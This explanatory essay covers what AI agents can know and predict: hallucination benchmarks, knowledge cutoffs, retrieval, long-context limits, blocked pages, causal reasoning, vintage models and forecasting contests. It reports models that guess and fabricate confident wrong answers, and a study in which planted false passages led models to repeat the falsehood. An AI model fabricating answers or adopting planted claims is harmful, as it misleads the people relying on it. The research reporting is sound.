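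*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, so post-training on their ratings can encourage guessing too. Even WildBench, a test that gives partial credit, may score "I don't know" below an answer with small fabrications.

### Tests that penalise wrong answers

AA-Omniscience, the test with the secret questions, deducts one point for each wrong answer. Scores run from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones gets 0. Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly.

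Gemini 4 Carbon currently leads with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 gets the most answers right, 68 per cent, but its net score means that about 22 per cent are wrong. When it doesn't have the right answer, it gives a wrong one roughly two times in three. This hallucination rate is only 11 per cent for Carbon, which, together with its net score, implies that about 59 per cent of its answers are right and 5 per cent are wrong. Carbon answers fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.1 but is much better at declining to answer when it would be wrong.

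A low hallucination rate can also come from excessive caution. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4 per cent, but it isn't among the top three on net score, so it must answer fewer than half of the questions correctly. Yet it has one of the best GPQA Diamond scores, another sign that scientific reasoning and factual recall are separate abilities.

Models have improved quickly. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, the best net score was 33 and the lowest hallucination rate was 17 per cent. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the real improvement is probably larger than the change in scores. Artificial Analysis (2025) found that larger models tended to know more, but size alone did not guarantee a better net score. Llama 3.1 405B beat larger versions of Kimi K2 because it hallucinated less.

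Another way to test whether a model knows its limits is to ask how confident it is. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80 per cent confidence, about 80 per cent of them are right. In the first results from Humanity's Last Exam, all the models were badly calibrated and often gave wrong answers with high confidence. These results overstate the problem, because the organisers had selected questions that models got wrong. Even a model that was well calibrated in general would have looked overconfident on them. Any errors in the answer key would make it look even more overconfident.

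Models may guess because guessing is rewarded or because they lack knowledge. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but do not separate them experimentally. There is some direct evidence that rewards matter. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), researchers rewarded models for saying "I don't know" during training. A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models.

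So developers can make a model guess less without teaching it any new facts. How cautious it should be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A penalty of one point makes sense for a quiz, where a wrong answer does about as much harm as a right one does good. But releasing a predator that nobody can recall is far worse than leaving the beetles alone for another season, so an agent that would release it on a 51 per cent chance of being right is not nearly cautious enough.

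## What a running system can look up

A model that can't recall a fact may still find it through retrieval, in which software searches the web or a collection of documents and adds the results to the model's input. Retrieval can also supply information about events since the model's training.

### The knowledge cutoff

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training corpus contains little or nothing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026 for that model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives June 2026 for a model released on 1 September, so its stored knowledge was already about two months old at release. Anthropic says it will not retire the model before September 2027, when that knowledge will be more than a year old.

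The boundary of a model's knowledge is less sharp than a single cutoff date suggests. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 to find the dates when their scores dropped. Claude Sonnet 4, which had a declared cutoff of January 2025, averaged 1.25 out of 2 for events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. The score of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b dropped in September 2023, ten months before its declared cutoff.

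*Dated Data* (2024) gives one reason for such gaps. A newly collected web archive contains many old pages, so a model with a declared cutoff in 2023 may have learned only the 2022 version of a tax code. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) found that a model's knowledge can also extend a few months past the stated date. Asking a model for its cutoff is not a reliable check. Grok-4 gave November 2023, which was about a year too early.

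Even a model that has learned of a change may answer as if it hadn't. On 1 July 2025 Vietnam reduced its provinces from 63 to 34. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models and found at least 20 that knew about the reform. When asked which province an old address was in, 14 of those 20 gave only the new province at most 11 per cent of the time. When the question included a date after the reform, this rose to as much as 100 per cent. A likely reason is that far more text describes the old map, which makes the old province the more probable answer unless the question points to the present.

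### From a question to a list of documents

Retrieval begins with a decision to search. Some products search for every question, while others leave the choice to the model, which may not notice that the answer depends on the date. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The model relied on older and less protective American limits and expressed no doubt, although the European Union had made exactly that level its limit in February 2024. Nothing in such a question mentions a law or a year. (Models also sometimes fail to call a tool they plainly need, which is a failure of behaviour rather than of access.)

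The model then writes a query, which reflects the model's assumptions. An agent that searches for "benefits of releasing insect-eating animals in cane fields" will mostly find benefits. A plain keyword search for the cane toad's current name, *Rhinella marina*, can also miss older papers, because much of the older research calls it *Bufo marinus*. The hardest dangers to find are those that haven't occurred to the agent. A search today can show within seconds that the toad's poison kills native predators, but an agent that never wonders about this has no reason to run it.

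Next, a search engine ranks the documents. The simplest method counts shared words. Many newer systems use embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network computes for each passage so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software computes such a list q for the query and compares it with the list d for each document:

similarity = (q · d) ÷ (|q| × |d|)

Here q · d is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and |q| and |d| are the lengths of the lists when treated as arrows in space. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and about 0 if the passages have nothing in common. The software then gives the model the highest-scoring passages, perhaps ten.

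This score measures resemblance, not truth. "The toads wiped out the beetles" and "The toads did not wipe out the beetles" describe the same subject in nearly the same words, so both will score well. Web search engines also tend to rank widely linked pages higher, which can push a technical report on sugar yields onto the fifth page of results.

### Seven books at a time

The model can read only what fits in its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at one time. All four current Claude models have a window of a million tokens, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*. At three quarters of a word per token, that is

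1,000,000 × 0.75 = 750,000 words, or 7.5 books of 100,000 words

GPT-6 Astra's context window is slightly larger, but it accepts at most 922,000 tokens of input, or about seven books. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and doubles the price for prompts above 272,000 tokens, so the longest allowed prompt costs about $18 before output charges.

A town library with 20,000 books of this length holds about 2.7 billion tokens. Having GPT-6 Astra read all of it to answer one question would take about 2,900 full prompts and cost about $53,000. OpenAI charges a tenth as much for text it has recently processed, but each further question would still cost more than $5,000. All the books Google counted in 2010 hold roughly 17 trillion tokens, and the first question put to them would cost $340 million. At 40 million tokens a minute, the highest standard rate limit OpenAI lists for the model, reading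 them would take nearly ten months. A system therefore has to search a library and read a few passages from it.

Models also use long inputs less well than short ones. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens. Extending the scoring from 128,000 tokens to a million lowered the average model's score by 24.3 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 8.5 per cent, while one version of GLM-4.7 lost 60.5 per cent. Scores fell most on finding evidence and answering questions from it. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 85 to 50 on a test of finding linked items scattered through a text, but it still scored 98 on learning a task from examples in its input.

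These scores are averages over all lengths up to the limit, so the drop at a full million tokens is probably larger. But the researchers cut out the middle of any text that was too long for a model's window, so part of the average drop comes from text that some models never received.

*CorpusQA* (2026), which asks questions about whole collections of documents, found a similar decline in an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 80 at 128,000 tokens and 51 at a million. Task difficulty matters as well as length. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), several leading models did well on the basic tasks, but their performance collapsed on harder versions.

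Models can also make up more answers when given longer inputs. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and found a median loss of 10.4 percentage points. When asked about things that the documents never mentioned, Llama 3.3 70B made up answers to 42 per cent of the questions at the shorter length and 54 per cent at the longer one. Someone asking about a side effect may therefore get a worse answer by giving a model a whole shelf of reports that never mention it than by giving it the right ten pages.

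### When the documents are wrong

The last step is to reconcile what the system has found with what the model has stored. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested how six models handle this, using 3,629 questions about dated news events. For each question, a model wrote three news-style passages: one supporting the right answer, one supporting a plausible false answer, and one containing no answer. The six models received one passage at a time.

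About half of the events happened after the models' cutoffs. On these, the models answered 1.3 to 10.0 per cent of questions correctly without a passage and 72 to 87 per cent with a true one. With a false passage, they gave the planted answer 72 to 94 per cent of the time. Models with no knowledge of an event therefore tend to repeat whatever a passage says about it.

Whether it is worth searching an imperfect source depends on how much harm an error does. If one passage in ten were false, GPT-5.1's results suggest that the system would answer about 78 per cent of questions correctly and about 9 per cent with the planted falsehood. For a quiz, that is far better than having no passage. But if a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one earns one, the expected score per hundred questions is about 78 − 83, or −5, which is slightly worse than never answering.

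Stored knowledge gives some protection against false passages. On events before its cutoff, GPT-5.1 gave the planted answer 43 per cent of the time. Lai and Huang then told the models to check whether the passage was reliable, and then either answer from it or decline. The share of planted answers rose from 43 to 75 per cent for GPT-5.1 and from 34 to 87 per cent for o4-mini. For example, o4-mini had correctly named Joe Biden's December 2020 nominee for health secretary despite a false passage, but with this instruction it switched to the planted name, Julian Castro.

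The trouble came largely from telling models to favour the passage over their own knowledge. On a set of recent events, telling them to do so without checking the passage also led them to give more planted answers, and adding the check reduced the number somewhat. A different instruction, which warned that passages might mislead and told models to trust their own knowledge first, restored between 82.5 and 98.9 per cent of the correct answers lost under the first instruction. That remedy works when the model already knows the right answer and so has the least need to search.

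The passages in this experiment were artificial, and the models could not look for a second source. A real agent can compare several documents, although five websites that copied the same press release count as only one piece of evidence.

In many conflicts, both documents were true when written. Phan and Nguyen gave models passages from before Vietnam's reform together with passages from after it. Small models that had not learned about the reform in training gave outdated answers to 14 to 30 per cent of the questions, compared with 0 to 5 per cent for five models that had. The five also differed in size or maker, so their prior knowledge may not fully explain the difference. Still, the result suggests that retrieval works better for a model that already knows something about the subject.

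### Pages that a system cannot open

Many newspapers and scientific journals have paywalls, so a visitor can read only the opening or the abstract before paying or logging in. An abstract may report that a predator ate a pest, while only the full text mentions the deaths of other species. Sites may also limit how many pages a visitor can open per minute.

Other sites refuse automated visitors altogether. Websites can block the crawlers that collect training text, the separate programs that fetch a page when a user asks about it, or both. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that in August and September 2025, 6.5 per cent of the million most-visited sites disallowed OpenAI's user-request program, 6.1 per cent disallowed Anthropic's, and 4.0 per cent disallowed Google's ordinary search crawler.

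Those figures are probably too low for late 2026. Cloudflare handles traffic for more than a fifth of the web. Its *New options to manage AI traffic* (2026) announced that, from 15 September, sites joining its service would by default block AI agents from pages with advertisements. The block covers the programs that fetch pages for chatbot users. Gulf News' *Millions of websites could start blocking AI bots today* reported that the same defaults would apply to existing free customers who had not chosen their own settings. Search crawlers are still allowed by default. An agent may therefore find a relevant page in its search results, with a line or two of its text, but be unable to open it.

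Publishers have a commercial reason for this, since a site funded by advertising earns nothing when a program reads the page for someone. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) cites a Pew study of 900 American adults, who clicked an ordinary search result in 15 per cent of Google visits without an AI summary and 8 per cent of visits with one.

One possible solution is to let agents pay. Under Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl, which has been in private testing since July 2025, a site can respond to a crawler's request with a price and the web's standard code for "payment required". In July 2026 the company began testing another scheme, Pay Per Use, which pays publishers when their content appears in an AI answer. This could favour pages with quotable findings over pages that an agent reads only to rule out a danger.

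Chowdhury proposes a system that any website could run without going through Cloudflare. A site would publish a file listing what each kind of automated visitor may do and at what price. In one of his examples, an agent pays one cent for each request to a premium page. An agent could also carry a signed token showing that its user has a subscription, without revealing who the user is. At one cent each, thirty premium pages would cost 30 cents, much less than filling GPT-6 Astra's window once. But this is a prototype by a single researcher, and publishers would set their own prices. The signatures would prove which company sent the agent, but not what the company did with the text afterwards.

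### Closed networks and private records

Some systems have no connection to the web. A hospital or an army may run a model on a closed network to keep its data from leaking, and a farm or a ship may have no signal. An organisation can also restrict web access where it exists. According to Anthropic's documentation, for example, an administrator can disable web search.

A system that runs offline on a small device can't search, and because its model has to be small, it also stores fewer facts. Going by the trend in Li's tests of obscure facts, a model with 7 billion parameters would score about 34 points lower than one with a trillion.

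An offline system can still search files on its own disk. The 4.5 billion words of English Wikipedia take up about 27 gigabytes at six bytes a word, which fits on a phone. A saved copy starts going out of date immediately, and it contains nothing about the farm's own fields.

Local facts of this kind are usually kept in private databases that public search engines do not list, such as maintenance logs, patient files and a company's record of complaints. An agent can use them only if the owner gives it permission and someone builds the connection. Owners have good reasons to refuse, such as the risk that an agent with access to every patient's file could leak them.

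Speed is another limit. If an agent takes two seconds to open and read a page, it needs a minute to read thirty pages in sequence. That delay hardly matters when a cooperative is choosing a method of pest control, but a system with ten seconds to close a valve must rely on the information it already has.

### Three systems at the same dam

Suppose an operator asks an agent whether to open a dam's gates tonight to lower the reservoir. One version of the agent has no outside connection, a second can search the web, and a third can also read the dam's instruments and records.

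| Question | No connection | Web search | Search, instruments and records |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can a sudden release do downstream? | Yes, from memory | Yes, with accident reports | Yes, with accident reports |
| Did the regulator change the limits last month? | No | Yes, if the notice is public | Yes, if the notice is public or on file |
| How high is the river now? | No | Only if someone publishes readings | Yes, where there is a working gauge |
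| What happened when this gate last opened so far? | No | Only if someone published it | Yes, if the log recorded it |
| Are there people at the campsite tonight? | No | Very unlikely | Only with a camera or a booking list |

The first agent can give a general warning that a sudden release may drown people downstream, which may be enough to make the operator check the riverbank. The second can add precedents and current rules. Only the third can learn much about conditions on this river tonight, and only where somebody has installed a sensor or kept a record.

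Giving the third agent more data doesn't guarantee that it will know the state of the dam. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested models on inputs of up to 512,000 tokens. The leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, were nearly perfect at finding a fact stated in the text. They did much worse when they had to work out a current state from a long series of changes, such as where a ball ends up after many swaps of the cups covering it. On three such tasks, they were often no better than simple baselines such as guessing.

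A log with thousands of lines such as "gate 3 raised 10 centimetres" poses the same problem. The model might find any single line and still be wrong about how far the gate is open now. Yen and colleagues told the models not to use code, but a deployed agent could write a short program to add up the movements. Better still, engineers could let it read the gate's current position directly.

Instruments also fail. If a gauge is stuck at yesterday's level, the agent needs a second gauge or a recent rainfall report to notice. With both, it would know the river's level at nine o'clock but would still have to predict how far the water will rise at the campsite by ten.

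## Predicting the consequences of an action from text

Understanding the consequences of an action means being able to predict what would happen if it were taken. Before opening a dam's gate, for example, an agent needs to know what doing so would do to the water, not just the river's current level. Records of what usually occurs together can lead to the wrong prediction. Operators open gates when the reservoir is high, so the dam's logs show open gates alongside high water. A system that had learned only this pattern might expect opening a gate to fill the reservoir.

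### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels. Questions of association are about what tends to occur together, questions of intervention are about what would happen if someone did something, and counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a particular case if someone had acted differently. Answers at one level generally aren't enough to answer questions at the next.

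Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with the same disease, half of them severely ill, and its doctors give a drug mostly to the sickest.

| | Treated | Died | Untreated | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| Mildly ill | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All patients | 500 | 165 (33%) | 500 | 100 (20%) |

At the level of association, treatment goes with death: 33 per cent of the treated patients died and only 20 per cent of the others. Yet within each group the treated patients did better. To find out what would happen if the hospital treated everyone, we have to take the death rate in each group and weight it by the size of that group:

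P(death | do(treat)) = 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 22.5 per cent

P(death | do(don't treat)) = 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 35 per cent

Pearl's "do" means that someone sets the treatment, rather than just observing who received it. The drug cuts the death rate by 12.5 percentage points, although the raw totals make it look as if the drug increases deaths. This calculation assumes that severity was the only thing that affected both the doctors' choices and the patients' chances, which the table can't confirm. Someone has to know how the doctors chose, or run a trial in which a coin toss decides who gets the drug.

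Suppose a severely ill woman went without the drug and died, and we want to know whether it would have saved her. Of every 100 such patients, 60 die without the drug and 40 die with it. The drug may save 20 of the 60 and do nothing for anyone else, in which case there is a one in three chance that it would have saved her. But the same figures fit a drug that saves all 60 and kills the 40 who would have recovered on their own, in which case it would have saved her. Even a perfect trial can't distinguish these cases without some knowledge of how the drug works.

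An agent choosing an action mostly needs to know the effects of possible interventions. Learning from a single disaster, such as the introduction of cane toads to Queensland, requires a counterfactual, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the growers had left the toads in Hawaii.

### Causal facts at second hand

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next word, which is a task of association. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue in *Causal Parrots* that language models therefore cannot be causal, and they offer an explanation for why the models sometimes seem to be.

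Zečević and colleagues explain this with structural causal models, which list a set of variables and give a rule for how each one depends on its causes. One such model might describe toads, poison and lizards. The written record also contains sentences about that system, such as "the toad's poison kills lizards". The researchers define a "meta" causal model as one whose variables are causal facts of this kind. A program trained on the record can learn to associate that sentence with questions about toads and lizards, and so answer correctly without representing how poison works. The researchers conjecture that language models succeed at causal questions only where the training text contained such facts, which the models recite like parrots. In their experiments, the language models of the time were weak even at this recitation.

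Pearl's warning applies to observations that come without causal assumptions, but human writing is full of such assumptions. Much of it also describes interventions. Medical journals describe what happened after researchers gave a drug to randomly chosen patients, repair manuals explain what happens if you loosen a bolt, and parents write online about what happened when they took away a phone. A model that learns to predict the results of trials from descriptions of their methods has learned something about intervention, even though it has never treated anyone. Medical students also learn most of what they know about drugs from reading.

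The reply applies only to interventions that someone carried out and wrote up, and failed trials are less likely to be published. The disagreement is therefore about new cases. If Zečević and colleagues are right, a model should do badly on a causal question whose answer is not in its training text.

### A theorem about agents that adapt

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask what an agent must have learned if it copes well with distributional shifts, which are changes to the process that produces the agent's situation. They measure performance by regret, the difference between the best reward available and the reward the agent gets. Researchers already knew that an agent with a good causal model can keep its regret low after such a shift. Richens and Everitt prove the converse, that any agent whose regret stays within a bound across a large enough set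 of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that produces its situation. For an optimal agent, the model is exact.

A small invented example gives the idea of the proof. An agent bets on whether a lawn will be wet and wins a point if it is right. With the sprinkler off, rain wets the lawn 20 per cent of the time. An experimenter then switches the sprinkler on with probability q and tells the agent what q is. An agent that bets as well as possible will change its bet from "dry" to "wet" at the value of q where the two are equally likely. If it changes at q = 0.4, then

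0.4 × P(wet | do(sprinkler on)) + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.5

and the unknown probability must be 0.95. The experimenter has read a causal fact off the agent's bets, so the agent must have contained that fact in some form. An agent with a little regret changes its bet somewhere near 0.4, and the experimenter gets an approximate answer.

Nobody has shown that language models meet the theorem's condition of low regret across many shifts, although they seem to cope with almost anything. High scores under familiar conditions don't establish this. If a model has learned only associations, the theorem implies that it must fail under some shift, but not which one or how likely that shift is in practice. The main result also concerns tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't affect the relevant variables, just as betting on the lawn doesn't change the lawn. Releasing a predator, however, changes the ecosystem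 that determines whether the release was a good idea.

The theorem implies that if a model trained on text behaved well in every changed circumstance, it would have learned a causal model, wherever it got the information. This undermines the sceptical claim that a system could adapt that well with no causal knowledge. Experiments are needed to show whether any model does.

### Models that stop in 1930 and 1913

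To test whether a model can infer something it hasn't read, researchers have to make sure the answer wasn't in its training data. This is hard with current models. A model asked in 2026 to predict the events of 1935 from the newspapers of 1930 has already been trained on accounts of what happened. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) points out that telling the model to act as if it were living in 1930 does not reliably remove this later knowledge.

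In *Vintage Large Language Models*, Evans proposed training models only on text from before a chosen date. If the text ended in 2019, it wouldn't cover the pandemic, and researchers could score the model's forecasts for the years up to 2024. Several groups have since built vintage models with much earlier cutoff dates. The largest is Levine and colleagues' talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931.

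Levine and colleagues gave talkie short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day" and measured how surprising it found them. "Surprising" has a technical meaning here, close to the error in pretraining:

surprise in bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the description) ÷ length of the description in bytes

Surprise rose for events after 1930, most sharply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

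In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a 7.24-billion-parameter model they trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They used descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. The model averaged 1.235 bits per byte on events before its cutoff and 1.604 on later ones. For a 100-byte description, the difference is about 37 bits, so the model would give the later description a probability more than 100 billion times lower.

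These results mainly confirm that the models lack information about what came after their cutoffs, and they are little evidence of whether the models can predict events. A description of a moon landing or a computer company contains words that were rare or unknown in 1913, so the model would assign it a low probability even if it could predict the event in other terms. A fairer test would compare the probabilities the model assigns to two equally fluent descriptions, one of something that happened and one of something that didn't.

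Vintage models are also poor at recalling events from before their cutoff. Luo and colleagues tested several of them on events that a modern model could identify and date. For events before the cutoff, the best version of the 1913 model gave the right year and some correct further detail 6.2 per cent of the time, compared with 34.5 per cent for Talkie. A model that can't recall when a well-known treaty was signed is unlikely to predict a future treaty, so its failures are weak evidence of what a larger model could infer from the same books.

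Talkie and smaller models like it had one small success, in writing Python, a language invented six decades after their texts end. Levine and colleagues showed them a few example programs and asked for new ones. With 100 attempts per problem, the models solved a few. In one case, talkie was given a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it had to write the function that decodes it. It copied the encoder and changed a plus sign to a minus. All the correct answers were either one-line programs or small changes to the examples, and models trained on the web did far better. But no text from 1930 contained these answers, and the success rate rose slowly as the models got larger.

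Later facts can also leak into the training text. An earlier version of talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed his New Deal laws. The current version can give some details of the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues found that an early version of their 1913 model could describe the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, and traced the leak to the *Journal of the House of Representatives*. The catalogue dated the series by its first year, 1789, so recent volumes passed the filter. Such leaks are rare. In their test, no vintage model showed knowledge of more than 0.9 per cent of the events after its cutoff, even on the more lenient marking. But even a rare leak can mislead someone looking for foresight, because they will pick out the few striking successes, where a leak matters most.

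Experiments with vintage models have shown that a model can extend a pattern to a kind of task that is new to it, but not yet that it can infer the future from the past. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. No model built so far comes close. A more modest test would be to ask a good 1930 model about releasing cane toads in Queensland. If it raised the danger of the toads' poison unprompted, it would have drawn a conclusion that people who read the same literature missed.

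### Forecasting contests

Current models can face a cleaner test, on questions whose answers don't exist yet. Forecasters give a probability for each event, and the organisers wait to see what happens. The usual measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Always forecasting 50 per cent gives a score of 0.25.

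Superforecasters, people with the best records in earlier forecasting tournaments, set the human standard. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study found that they could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

The AI systems that compete with human forecasters are usually language models inside a program that manages the research. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes asking one such system for the chance that the rate of common colds would halve by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three subsidiary agents and read 16 websites. After five minutes it answered 7 per cent, explaining that several unlikely efforts would all have to succeed: developing vaccines against more than 200 viruses, getting them approved and widely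 used within 14 years, and finding a way to measure the result.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its test. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. AI systems had matched the superforecasters on the data questions by May. In July a system from Cassi AI also ranked above them on the market questions, which more often concern one-off events.

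Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters had made their predictions in July 2024, largely working alone, and that the AI systems had kept improving since then. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute also lists the age of the human data as a caveat and planned a new round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment also questioned whether the systems were forecasting at all. On market questions, every competitor receives a recent market price, and the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an earlier model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received.

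Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated the score a competitor would get by submitting that price as its forecast. ForecastBench converts Brier scores to an index on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one that always answers 50 per cent scores 50.

| Competitor, market questions, August 2026 | Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models with the price | 68.1 |
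| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

The simple models barely beat chance without the market price, and when given it, they did worse than if they had repeated it unchanged. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters seemed to improve on it clearly, and no entry's advantage remains significant after correcting for the 527 tests. Much of the models' apparent insight into world events therefore comes from the people who set the price, although the best systems probably add something.

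Metaculus, a forecasting platform, keeps its human comparison up to date by having professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as the bots each season. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well. The results are from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
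| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap in summer 2026 is far too small to be significant. The professionals still had an edge as individuals, since four of the ten finished ahead of every bot. An AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The humans in the cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and its questions only cover events up to about four months ahead.

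These contests suggest that the best AI systems are now about as good as the best people at short-range forecasts. Reading contributes a lot to their performance. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes how Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. The forecaster thinks AI makes up for weaker judgement by doing in half an hour the research that would take him a week.

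### From "will it happen?" to "what if we do this?"

Most contest questions are about what will happen, but an agent needs to know what will happen if it acts, and skill at the first does not guarantee skill at the second. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* separates plain forecasts from conditional and causal ones. "Will the Democrats win?" is a plain question, and "If the Democrats win, will the economy be bad the following year?" is a conditional one. The answer to the conditional question may be yes because a bad economy helps the Democrats win and then persists, even if their policies do no harm. Taking that answer as evidence that a Democratic win damages the economy would repeat the hospital's error.

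About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on plain ones. The institute's experts expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters. They had no reliable current measurement.

A system can get closer to a causal answer by making a separate forecast for each combination of circumstances, much as the hospital calculation separated severe from mild cases. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, which is too many to ask of a person but practical for a machine. The method still fails if the system leaves out a circumstance that matters, and nobody can check the answer for a real event such as an election, because it happens only once.

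The institute avoids this problem by using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on, repeating this many times. They can then compare a model's causal forecast with the decision's actual effects. A game is simpler than an economy, so if models confuse conditional with causal questions in Freeciv, they probably confuse them in economic policy too.

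### Predicting experiments before they are published

Scientific experiments are a more direct test, because researchers intervene and a control group shows what would have happened otherwise. If the results are unpublished when the model's training ends, the model can't recite them.

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting results of social science experiments using large language models*, collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with about 105,000 participants and 476 measured effects. In a typical experiment, some people read a persuasive message, others don't, and everyone then states an opinion. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate the answers of many different Americans under each condition, and took the difference between the average answers as the predicted effect. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, and 0.90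 for studies that were unpublished when GPT-4 was trained. GPT-4 did at least as well as the people the researchers asked to make forecasts. The work appeared in *Nature* in 2026. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) extends the question to economics.

A model that could only repeat recorded results should have done much worse on the unpublished studies, so this is real evidence that a model can go beyond them. But a correlation measures only whether larger predictions go with larger effects. If GPT-4 had doubled every prediction, the correlation would still be 0.85. An official could use such predictions to pick the best of ten messages, but could be badly misled about whether that message is worth its cost.

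*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) warns that simulated people may match the answers in a real survey, including the split by age and party, and still react to a message differently from real people. Suppose that 60 per cent of the public supports a policy and a message raises this to 62. A simulation that gives 60 per cent with or without the message is very realistic but wrongly predicts that the message has no effect.

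*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) tested language models and 171 neuroscientists on pairs of abstracts. One abstract was the real summary of a recent paper, and the other had the same background and methods but findings altered in a plausible way. A model's choice was the version to which it assigned the higher probability. On average, the models picked the real abstract 81 per cent of the time and the neuroscientists 63 per cent, where guessing would score 50.

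This is the paired test that the vintage models still lack. It is hard to pass by matching vocabulary, because both versions use nearly the same words. But like the multiple-choice science exams, it doesn't show whether a model would notice a danger not listed among the options.

The experiments in both studies also resemble many earlier ones. Social scientists have tested thousands of persuasive messages, so a new one rarely differs much from all of them. The results support the view that models can fill in gaps between known interventions, but they are much weaker evidence that models can predict the effects of interventions unlike anything on record.

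### Chaos

Some predictions fail however much a system has read. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, base their case on chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially:

error after t days = initial error × 2^(t ÷ d)

Here d is the time in which the error doubles. If d is two days, an error of 0.1 degrees becomes 3.2 degrees after ten days. Measuring twice as precisely extends the forecast by only two days. In the real atmosphere, each further gain in precision adds less time than the last, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms.

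According to Heninger and Johnson, weather simulations become useless after about ten days, when they do worse than the historical average for the place and season. The Hindustan Times reports that forecasts become random after about fifteen days. Written knowledge of meteorology doesn't help, because the missing information is the exact current state of the atmosphere. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some aspects of human behaviour unpredictable too, though they describe this as partly unsolved.

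Long-run averages may remain predictable when single events are not. A reader of the post also made the more practical objection that people handle chaotic systems mostly by steering them. A good pinball player keeps the ball away from the parts of the table where small differences matter most. Similarly, a dam operator doesn't need to know whether it will rain in three weeks, because she can leave spare room in the reservoir and adjust the gates as the rain arrives.

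I would give this objection a lot of weight for dams and much less for toads.

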